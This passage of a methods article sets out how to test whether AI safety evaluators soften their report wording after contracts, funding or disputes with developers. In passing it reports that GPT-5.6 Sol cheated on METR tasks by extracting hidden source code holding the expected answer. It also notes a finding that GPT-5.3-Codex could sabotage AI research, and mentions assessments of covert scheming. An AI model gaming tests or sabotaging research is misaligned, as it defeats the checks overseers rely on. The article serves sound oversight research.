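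OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement, which refers to "deep access" to internal models and systems. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

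The terms differ so much that the researcher should enter four events:

- Apollo will spend its four months assessing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing its scope.
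- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Mowshowitz reports that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. If the report is correct, Goodfire has shown some independence, but it is also assessing the models of a possible buyer. That could influence it more than access does.

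The pressure on all four groups probably began before 16 November. In October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors, and one of the researchers it had just dismissed said he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Evaluators have a lot to lose while a contract is unsigned, so reports about OpenAI from October and early November belong in a separate negotiation period. Counting them as "before" would make the later reports look firmer by comparison if evaluators softened their language during the talks.

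California also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's lawyers now have another reason to read assessors' drafts closely, and the assessors have another reason to check every accusation. This extra scrutiny from either side could add hedges to the reports, even without any threat to the assessors' access.

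### New money

According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments are promises that donors may pay over several years, while contributions are money that METR recorded for a single year. In its November 2025 progress report, METR said that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The commitments are almost five times the combined total of about $15 million.

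METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, thanks donors for support that had already helped METR hire researchers and operations staff. The funding change therefore spans roughly February to August, although it became public only in August. According to Business Standard, METR's chief executive said in September that it was still struggling to hire enough researchers, so some of the money may not affect its reports for a while.

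Over the same months, METR began to assess whole companies and got deeper access to them. It wrote that this access allowed it to state its conclusion about risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects", which is a reason to expect firmer wording that has nothing to do with money. If a count found fewer hedges in 2026, new funding, a new mandate and better access could each explain the drop. The funding change should therefore be marked as coinciding with other changes, and it can't show on its own that better-funded evaluators write more boldly. METR would also still need access from developers, even with more money from donors.

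Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is a more direct financial tie. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would place staff inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it would pay for this work itself because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

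By early October a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to be the kind of tie they had in mind. The letter did not change any evaluator's incentives, so it isn't an event to test for a change in tone, but it suggests that it would be useful to record what other business each evaluator has with the developer.

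Accenture has no earlier series of reports on frontier models, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible. Researchers could instead compare its future reports on Anthropic with those of METR, which also works inside Anthropic but funds its own work. Payment would not be the only difference, since a consulting firm and a research nonprofit may write reports differently and study different questions.

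Apollo Research changed its legal form rather than its funder. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that receives donations on behalf of another project, to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but also has a stated public purpose. A company that sells its services may be more anxious to keep its customers, which could affect the wording of its reports. But Apollo had discussed the change in public since 2023 (Apollo Research, 2026), so its staff had years to adjust and a sudden shift in wording in January is unlikely. The norms on conflicts of interest that it published two months before the announcement could also counteract that pressure.

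Sixteen days after the announcement, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Scheming research* lists this next to a finding from the same day that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research. A count of hedges would include the alarming report on OpenAI's model but miss the lack of a report on Anthropic's. The event list should therefore include assessments that an evaluator began or considered but did not complete.

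OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024. Epoch disclosed the support in December, so dating the funding from the disclosure would wrongly place the launch in the period before it. FrontierMath produces scores with little prose, so it is less useful for testing wording than for showing this dating problem.

### People who moved, and people who lost their jobs

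A change of staff can alter an evaluator's wording even if nobody is under pressure, because people write differently. Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, moved to METR in January 2026. She came from a funder rather than a developer, so her arrival gave METR no new reason to please the companies it tests. The pilot for the *Frontier Risk Report* began in February, so a change in METR's wording that spring could reflect her influence or the new kind of assessment. Only reports that name their authors could help separate the two.

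The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's evaluator, had two leadership changes in 2026. In April, Transformer reported that Chris Fall, formerly of the Department of Energy, would become director. The Commerce Department had reportedly been bringing in Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but reversed the decision. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

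Three months is too short to establish how the center wrote under Fall. The government's relationship with developers was also changing. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. A government that can hold back a model has less need to keep its developer happy, whoever runs the center.

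A letter of 7 September 2026 from the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) addresses de Zoete as director of the UK institute. It shows that he had the post by then, but not when he took it. This change can't go on the list until the researcher finds an official notice of his appointment.

OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 are harder to classify, because the people dismissed worked for the developer. OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed the two researchers' account and said it remained committed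 to working with outside assessors.

A researcher can use the date without deciding who is right. If employees became more reluctant to talk, evaluators lost information whatever OpenAI's motive was. However, all three people dismissed had been closely involved with METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack. If Balesni and Korbak are right, that work may have contributed to the dismissals, so the rule about criticism excludes the event for METR. It can stay on the list for Apollo and Transluce, marked to show that both were about to sign agreements with OpenAI.

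None of these events involves a senior author leaving an evaluator to join a developer, which is the move most likely to raise suspicion. Hashim describes economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser taking jobs at AI companies in 2026, and argues that access may tempt them even more than money. If an evaluator's author did the same, the date of the new job would probably be too late to use in a test, because someone who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to write gently in the months before an offer. The researcher should also record when talks began, if either party discloses it.

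### What each event should do to the wording

The predictions below compare two explanations. If the evaluator is protecting its relationship with a developer, any change should appear mainly in alarming claims about that developer. If only the evaluator's evidence has changed, alarming and reassuring claims should change together.

| Event | Happened | Became public | Evaluator exposed | If it is protecting a relationship | If only its evidence changed |
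|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final GPT-5.5 safeguards not verified (separate list) | April 2026 | April 2026 | UK institute | More hedges in criticism of OpenAI's safeguards | More hedges in all claims about those safeguards |
| Exclusion from Mythos 5.1 (separate list) | By 1 September 2026 | By 9 September | UK institute | More hedges in alarming claims about Anthropic only | No findings on Mythos 5.1 before release, other wording unchanged |
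| White House request | By 24 September 2026 | 24 September | UK institute | Little change towards either developer | Fewer or later reports, with more hedges of both kinds |
| OpenAI's agreements | 16 November 2026, with talks by October | 16 November | Apollo, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | More hedges in alarming claims about OpenAI, starting during the talks | Fewer hedges of both kinds, only within the agreed scope and after work starts |
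| METR's new funding | About February to August 2026 | August 2026 | METR | Fewer hedges in alarming claims, if money makes it bolder | Fewer hedges of both kinds |
| Anthropic's payment of Accenture | September 2026 | September 2026 | Accenture | More hedges in alarming claims than an unpaid evaluator uses | No difference if access is equal |
| Apollo's new legal form | January 2026 | 20 January 2026 | Apollo | More hedges in alarming claims about its customers | No change |
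| Cotra's move | January 2026 | Date to confirm | METR | No change | No change, so a shift would suggest personal style or the new mandate |
| OpenAI's dismissals | October 2026 | October 2026 | Apollo, Transluce | More hedges in alarming claims about OpenAI | More hedges of both kinds where claims rely on talking to staff |

OpenAI's agreements are the most promising entry, because the two explanations predict changes in opposite directions and at different times. Most of the reports needed to test them will appear in 2027. METR's funding is much less useful because both explanations predict fewer hedges in alarming claims, so only reassuring claims could provide evidence for one over the other.

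## Testing whether the wording shifted

Once each report has a hedge rate and each event has a date, a researcher can compare the reports from before and after an event. Hedge rates vary between reports even when nothing has happened, so the researcher must test whether the difference is larger than ordinary variation. If it is, something other than the event may still explain it.

### Before and after one event

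The simplest design subtracts one average from another:

- shift = average hedge rate after the event − average hedge rate before it

If an evaluator averaged 20 hedges per 1,000 words before a dispute and 26 afterwards, the rate rose by 6. In this before-and-after comparison, the whole change is attributed to the dispute. The comparison is usable only when there are several reports from each period, the rate was steady before the dispute and nothing else relevant changed at about the same time.

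A gradual trend can easily look like a sudden shift. Suppose an evaluator's rate rises by 0.5 with every report, regardless of any event. If 12 reports came before the event and three after it, the later ones are on average 7.5 places further along the series. Subtracting the earlier reports' average rate from the later reports' average then gives a shift of 3.75, even though the rate didn't jump at the event.

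A design known as an interrupted time series allows for such a trend. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used it on the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. They wanted to know whether scientific writing changed course after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each feature of the writing, they fitted the monthly averages to this equation:

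- average in month *t* = baseline + *a* × *t* + *b* × *after* + *c* × *months since the event* + error

Here *after* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, *a* is the existing trend, *b* is a sudden jump, and *c* is the change in the trend. For hedge words, *c* was negative in abstracts on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but positive in medicine, so the same date can mark opposite changes in different groups of writers.

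Hubarava and Ineichen had between 83 and 136 monthly averages for each field. If an evaluator has published only three reports since an event, fitting both a jump and a new trend to them leaves almost no data for checking the fit. A researcher studying evaluators should therefore estimate a jump and, at most, one steady trend.

### Comparing with an evaluator or developer the event did not touch

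If new models make every evaluator hedge more, a before-and-after comparison will blame the event. Difference in differences deals with this by subtracting the change at an evaluator that the event did not affect:

- effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The UK AI Security Institute was exposed to the White House's request in September 2026, and METR could serve as a comparison. Suppose the institute's rate rose from 20 to 27 hedges per 1,000 words while METR's rose from 18 to 22. The effect would be 7 − 4, or 3 hedges per 1,000 words. METR's lower starting rate doesn't matter because the method compares changes.

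The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the exposed evaluator's rate would have changed by the same amount as the comparison's, on average. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) adds that the exposed group must not have reacted before the event. OpenAI's four assessors would violate that condition if they softened their wording during the contract talks.

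A researcher could also use a different developer as the comparison, such as by comparing Apollo Research's alarming claims about OpenAI with its alarming claims about Anthropic, before and after the agreement with OpenAI. Apollo's house style would largely cancel out. But if Apollo hoped for a similar agreement with Anthropic and softened its wording about both companies, the difference would be close to zero and the researcher would miss the change.

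Subtracting a second set of averages also adds its random variation. Reports on the same model help here, since a model that is hard to judge should make both evaluators hedge. If hedge rates have a standard deviation of *s* and the two evaluators' rates for the same model have a correlation of *r*, the difference between them has this standard deviation:

- *s* × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

When *s* is 4, the result is 5.7 if the rates are uncorrelated and 2.5 if their correlation is 0.8. The comparison reduces the noise only when the correlation is above 0.5.

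There are also too few evaluators for the usual test of statistical significance. Researchers commonly require a p-value of 0.05 or less, meaning that a result at least this large would occur no more than 5% of the time if the event had no effect. One way to calculate the p-value is to treat each comparison evaluator in turn as if it were the exposed one and count how often the estimated effect is at least as large. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, point out that when only one group is exposed, this p-value cannot fall below 1 ÷ (number of comparison groups + 1). With three comparison evaluators, the minimum is 0.25. Reaching 0.05 takes 19, and there are far fewer established evaluators of frontier models than that.

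When an event exposes several evaluators, another test is possible. It assumes that if the event had no effect, each evaluator's change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall. OpenAI's agreements exposed four evaluators, so there are 16 possible combinations of rises and falls. Even if all four hedged more, the p-value would be 0.125, because two of the 16 combinations (all rises and all falls) are that extreme. Alvarez and colleagues note that this kind of test needs at least six exposed groups to reach 0.05.

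### Placebo dates

A researcher can also repeat the calculation on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If many of these dates show a shift as large as the one at the real event, the real shift is not unusual. The p-value is the share of all the dates, including the real one, with a shift at least as large as the real one.

As a placebo test, Hubarava and Ineichen moved their break to each January from 2018 to 2021, where their data went back far enough. For em dashes in AI abstracts, the trend changed by 0.47, 0.81, 0.96 and 1.18 standard deviations per year at the placebo dates and by 2.35 at the real one. Trends often changed in the same direction at the placebo dates, which suggests that the writing was already drifting. The change was largest at the real date in 19 of the 20 comparisons they displayed, but none of the 20 concerned hedge words. They do not claim that language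 models caused the changes, since translation tools, editorial practice and fashion could have contributed.

With 15 reports in order and at least three on each side of the cut, a researcher can place the cut at any of ten dates, from after the third report to after the twelfth. Even if the real event's date shows the largest shift, the p-value is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10, so this test can never reach 0.05. Allowing a single report on one side raises the number of dates to 14 but lowers the minimum p-value only to 0.07.

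The comparisons at the ten dates also overlap. Moving the cut by one place moves only one report to the other side, so a real shift will make neighbouring dates look like shifts too. Alvarez and colleagues explain that tests based on earlier periods typically need many of them, and that the random variation has to behave the same way throughout. An evaluator that has changed its methods several times in two years hardly meets that condition. Placebo dates are still worth testing, because if, say, four of the ten show a shift as large as the event's, the researcher has no reason to think the event was special.

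### How large a shift would have to be

Before running a test, a researcher should calculate how large a shift it could detect. The numbers below are illustrative, since the true variation between evaluators' reports is unknown. Suppose an evaluator's hedge rates average 20 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 4, and that 12 reports came before an event and three after it. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated shift would typically be from the true one, is:

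- 4 × √(1/12 + 1/3) ≈ 2.6

With this few reports, an estimated shift must be at least about 2.16 standard errors, or 5.6, to be significant at the 5% level. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift, the true shift must be about 3.03 standard errors, or 7.8, which is 39% of the base rate of 20. If an evaluator increased its hedging by a quarter, the test would probably miss it.

| Design, with a standard deviation of 4 | Standard error | Shift detected 80% of the time | Share of a base rate of 20 |
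|---|---|---|---|
| 12 reports before, 3 after | 2.6 | 7.8 | 39% |
| 8 before, 7 after | 2.1 | 6.3 | 31% |
| 12 before, 3 after, allowing for a steady trend | 3.6 | 11.0 | 55% |
| 12 before, 3 after, minus an unrelated evaluator with the same numbers | 3.7 | 10.6 | 53% |
| 12 before, 27 after | 1.4 | 4.0 | 20% |

The designs that guard best against a false explanation are also the least able to detect a real shift in wording. Waiting for more reports helps, but METR has published 14 of its 15 listed model reports since August 2024, and at that pace 27 more would take about four years.

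A weak test also overestimates the shifts it detects. If the true shift were 4, the design with 12 reports before and three after would detect it only about 30% of the time, when chance had pushed the estimate up to 5.6 or more. The published figure would then be at least 40% too high.

METR's own model reports can't yet support a before-and-after test of a 2026 event, because fewer than three have come out since any of those events. Splitting METR's list into the first 12 reports and the last three puts the dividing line between August and November 2025, before any of the 2026 events. Only the reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after Ajeya Cotra joined METR in January 2026, and Anthropic could edit the draft of the Opus report.

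The calculation also assumes that hedge rates vary as much after the event as before it, so that the 12 earlier reports can show how much variation to expect. A common alternative estimates the variation separately before and after the event. When Alvarez and colleagues simulated that approach with 100 unaffected units and three affected ones, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 22% of the time. With one affected unit, the rate was 84%. A researcher who uses standard software may therefore get a convincing p-value from almost no evidence.

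Treating sentences as separate observations makes this worse. Fifteen reports might contain 3,000 sentences, but sentences in the same report share authors, a model, a set of test results and perhaps a lawyer. An event that changes one report changes many of its sentences at once, so the researcher still has only three reports from after the event.

Short reports also make hedging rates noisier. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report has roughly 665 words, excluding its note on independence. At an underlying rate of 20 hedges per 1,000 words, it would contain about 13. If hedges occurred independently, chance alone would typically change that count by three or four, or about 5.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 1.8 per 1,000 in a 6,000-word report. Researchers can give longer reports more weight, as Hubarava and Ineichen did for months with more papers.

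### Testing many events and word lists

A researcher who tests ten events with four word lists runs 40 tests. If no event had any effect, a 5% significance threshold would still produce two false positives on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 87%. Someone who published only the most striking result would therefore be likely to report a shift even if no event had changed the evaluators' wording.

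The strictest common remedy divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.00125. Hubarava and Ineichen used a milder one, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the next with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The researcher finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that result and all those ranked before it. The procedure aims to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the accepted results. A test with ten placebo dates fails under either method, because its p-value is never below 0.10.

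With so few reports, it is better to name one event and one measure as the main test and treat the rest as exploration. The researcher also has to count informal attempts as tests, such as trying three cut dates or dropping an awkward report and rerunning the analysis, even if only one test appears in the final paper.

### Other reasons for the wording to change

A shift that passes these tests could still have an innocent cause, such as the models becoming more capable. An evaluator can say firmly that a model is safe when it fails nearly every dangerous task, but that becomes harder as models improve. Greater capability should therefore add hedges to reassuring claims and remove them from alarming ones, while softening would do the opposite. Another evaluator's report on the same model provides a further check.

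When evaluators have less access, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5's final safeguards, hedging should increase only in claims that depended on the missing evidence. If it also increases in other claims, reduced access cannot be the whole explanation.

A new type of report can change an evaluator's average even if nobody writes differently. Suppose an evaluator's reports on models average 20 hedges per 1,000 words and its reviews of developers' arguments average 30. If it used to publish only reports on models and now publishes equal numbers of both, its average rises to 25. Comparing only reports of the same type avoids this problem. For METR, that means keeping its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report out of the series of reports on models.

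New authors have a similar effect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, warns that a shift in vocabulary reflects both a change in writing and a change in who writes. The study uses two checks that would also suit evaluators' reports. It follows the same authors over time, and it looks at function words, such as "of" and "the", which depend much less on the subject.

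A legal template can add the same hedged sentences to every report from a certain date onward. If the shift disappears when the researcher removes those sentences, the template explains it. The researcher should then find out who introduced the template and why, since a developer may have demanded it after a dispute.

### When tests reach their ceiling

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how evidence can become less certain without any pressure from a developer. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

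The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR wrote that it did not consider any of the estimates robust, and this hedging was fully justified. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The standard estimate also has a wide 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time), with the top eight times the bottom. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR reported on seven months earlier, the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a ratio of less than five.

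METR was running out of difficult tasks for its tests. In March, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

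METR also changed its measurements. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. These changes came in the same months as Cotra's arrival and the start of METR's new funding. A researcher who found more hedging from spring 2026 onwards could not tell from timing alone which of these events, if any, explained it.

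Checking which claims are hedged is more useful. If hedging increased only in claims about time horizons, the ceiling could explain it. The researcher should also track METR's answer to a recurring question, such as whether the model could fully automate AI research. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it did not believe so. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the difficulty with cheating did not determine its answer. But relying partly on the developer's own evidence is another reason to hedge.

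The ceiling can also make reports look more certain by keeping some results out of them. METR says it publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. On its page, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon, and cited limited capacity as a general reason for gaps. If the hardest models to measure tend to be missing, the published estimates will need fewer hedges than a complete set would.

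### Drafting with language models

Evaluators may also have started to draft or edit with language models, as scientists have. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) compared word frequencies in biomedical abstracts with those predicted from earlier years. It estimated that authors had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts in the PubMed database with a language model. The words that had become unusually common were mostly stylistic verbs and adjectives, whereas earlier surges had involved nouns for new subjects.

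The change affects particular words much more than the language as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) fitted a trend to each word's frequency with a break at 2022 and found systematic shifts in slightly over a thousand words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used another method and found significant changes in 13% of the 71,993 words shared by its earlier and later texts. Some of these changes reflected new topics, so the study isolated the effect of style by comparing original texts with versions on the same topic that a language model had paraphrased.

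Whether these tools add or remove hedges depends on the model and the request. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predated ChatGPT. They counted qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. When the request was to make the text hold up under peer review, paragraphs analysing results had these rates:

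| Version | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 |

None of the models added such qualifications when asked only to polish the text. The rates were highest when the request mentioned concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. This is worrying for a study of evaluators, because an evaluator might well ask a model to prepare a draft for a developer's review, and the model could add hedges that nobody at the evaluator or the developer had chosen. Some of the changes might be improvements. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's work against the full papers and found that the claims it retracted were mostly overstated, but they judged most of the added qualifications redundant.

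People editing a model's draft can add hedges too. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted medical notes with the final versions clinicians approved. In passages they replaced, the clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people giving persuasive advice used hedges about 40% more often than the language models did. Moving from human to machine drafting could therefore reduce hedging in one evaluator's reports and increase it in another's.

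The best check is to ask the evaluator which tools it used and when. If it won't say, the researcher can have several language models rewrite the evaluator's older reports, with different instructions, and see how the hedge rate changes. Looking for words associated with AI, such as "delve", is less reliable. Hubarava and Ineichen found that use of "delve" rose sharply and then declined, so its absence from a 2026 report is weak evidence that the report was written without AI.

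It also helps to count hedges in texts that no developer has a reason to resent, such as METR's posts about its own statistical methods. If hedging increased as much in those posts as in its reports on OpenAI's models, a new tool or house style is a better explanation than a dispute with OpenAI. This comparison works only if the methods did not become more uncertain over the period the posts cover.

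### Controls that hide the effect

Controlling for all these rival explanations by comparing only reports that are alike in access, authors, length and type can be a mistake, because the event may have changed the wording by changing one of those things.

Suppose an evaluator averages 20 hedges per 1,000 words when it has deep access to a model and 28 when it has only black-box access. It always had deep access until a dispute with the developer. Because of the dispute, the developer now grants deep access for only one report in four, and the evaluator's average rises to 26. A researcher who compares only reports with the same access will find no shift, even though the dispute caused the whole increase of 6 by reducing the evaluator's access.

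The comparison at equal access instead tests whether the evaluator would have written differently with the same evidence, but it can mislead even about that. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a treatment that keeps weak patients alive. If researchers compare only survivors, the treated group contains more weak patients, and the treatment looks worse than it is. Similarly, a developer might continue to give deep access only to evaluators that write gently. The reports written with deep access after a dispute would then come from unusually gentle evaluators.

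Leaving out access isn't always safe either. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) finds that both controlling for such a variable and omitting it are hard to justify. Controlling for it works only if the event did not change it, and omitting it works only if it does not affect how the outcome would have developed without the event. Access to a model fails both conditions, since a dispute can reduce it and evaluators with less access have good reason to hedge more.

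*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends, as a general rule, not controlling for anything determined after the event, though it allows exceptions. For evaluators, that makes the following controls doubtful:

- access and testing time, if the developer reduced them because of the dispute
- authors, if somebody resigned over it
- report type, if the evaluator turned to reviewing documents because it could no longer test the model
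- length, if lawyers removed passages
- a legal template, if the developer required it afterwards

Access before the event and the evaluator's earlier hedge rate are safer controls. A model's capability is usually safe too if someone other than the evaluator measures it, because a quarrel with an evaluator is unlikely to make the model better or worse. The main result should be the total shift, estimated without the doubtful controls. The comparison at equal access can follow, clearly described as answering a narrower question.

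### What to register in advance

Because so many choices can change the answer, the researcher should publish the plan, with a date on it, before calculating any hedge rates. The plan should specify:

- the event, its date and any negotiation period to leave out
- the reports to include, and the rule for adding later ones
- one main measure, such as the hedge rate of alarming claims in summaries, with the finished word list
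- the comparison evaluator or developer
- the expected direction and the smallest shift that would matter
- the test, its threshold and the shift it could detect

Leaving the reports used to build the word list out of the test shrinks an already small sample. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends dividing the documents at random, developing the coding scheme on one part and estimating effects only on the other. An even split of 15 reports would leave seven or eight for the test, so it is better to develop the list on other evaluators' reports and on the same evaluator's blog posts. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) let a language model propose differences between two groups of documents, but they require separate documents and human labels to confirm them. Their method is for randomised trials, and access disputes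 are not randomly assigned.

A registered plan is most convincing when the reports do not exist yet, as with the assessors' coming reports on OpenAI. For older reports, the researcher should disclose which ones they had read before registering the plan. They should also check that the planned test can find a significant shift, because a test with ten placebo dates cannot do so at a 5% threshold.

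### Reporting a null result from a weak test

Suppose the design with 12 reports before and three after produces an estimated shift of 2 hedges per 1,000 words, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to 7.6. On a base rate of 20, the data are compatible with anything from an 18% fall in hedging to a 38% rise. This result does not show that the evaluator's wording stayed the same or that the evaluator is independent.

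A researcher can claim that there was no important shift only if the interval excludes every shift large enough to matter. If the plan set that size at 4 hedges per 1,000 words, an interval from −1 to 3 would support the claim, but one from −3.6 to 7.6 would be inconclusive. An accurate summary of the inconclusive result might be: "We estimate 2 more hedges per 1,000 words after the dispute, but with three later reports we could not reliably detect an increase smaller than 7.8."

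## Comparing versions and parallel accounts of the same work

When an evaluator has published too few reports to test for a shift, a researcher can sometimes compare two texts about the same work instead, such as two versions of one report, or an evaluator's report and the developer's summary of it. Both texts describe the same model and tests, so a more capable model or harder tasks can't explain differences in wording. Two versions of a report often have the same authors too, and may be only days apart.

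The evidence can still change between versions. A developer may answer a question the evaluator raised in its first draft, and the evaluator should then drop the related criticism. Comparing two versions also shows only what changed after the earlier one.

### Tracing claims from one version to the next

Zhu's study of developers' safety frameworks provides a method for comparing versions. He split each framework into separate commitments, looked for each one in the next version, and marked it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. He counted a material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. He counted it as partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the class it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance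 of the change, and as silent otherwise.

This gives two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes

Zhu's figures of 64% and 30% are these two rates for the eight pairs of versions whose developers had published an account of the revision. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up research, but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

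Zhu's figure of 75% for weakened or removed commitments includes those that moved to another document and excludes 173 new ones. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that developers were hiding the weakenings, because the people who write these accounts may just be more eager to describe what they added.

The study had no independent human coder, and Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Two language models mostly agreed with him about whether and how a commitment had changed. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only about 0.6 on a scale similar to kappa, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. The rates also depend on the unit of counting. The strict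 rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments.

For evaluators' reports, the unit would be a claim about a model or a developer's work, and the steps would be:

1. Split both texts into single claims and label each one alarming, reassuring or neither.
2. Match each claim to its counterpart in the other text.
3. Mark it as kept, softened, strengthened, removed or added. Here "softened" means less certain or less severe, whichever kind of claim it is.
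4. Record the reason the evaluator gave for the change, or write "none given".
5. Count the changes by direction.

The direction depends on the kind of claim:

- changes in the developer's favour = alarming claims softened or removed + reassuring claims strengthened or added
- changes against the developer = alarming claims strengthened or added + reassuring claims softened or removed

Some claims become firmer in one respect and weaker in another. Zhu counted these as weakened and flagged them, but a separate "mixed" category would suit evaluators' reports better, because a single sentence can become firmer about the evidence and less firm about the conclusion. Two people should mark the claims without knowing which text came first.

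### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research

On 27 April 2026, METR sent Anthropic two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The original review assessed the section as it stood that day. The updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assessed the section as METR expected it to read after Anthropic responded to the original. Because METR sent both on the same day, no dispute or staff move between the two reviews can explain their differences.

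The executive summaries match almost word for word:

| Subject | Original review | Updated review | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the report supports its conclusion | "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" | Same | Kept |
| Results of Anthropic's staff survey | "little evidence about the level of overall risk" | Same | Kept |
| How Anthropic presented its evidence | "a significant issue" | "We did not have any issues" | Alarming claim removed, reassuring claim added |
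| METR's view if it had only the report's evidence | "would likely disagree" | Same | Kept |
| Whether the risk is very low | Agrees | Same | Kept |

The one change concerns a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested it might, and Anthropic had followed up to clarify. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, so it objected to Anthropic counting that person as a "no".

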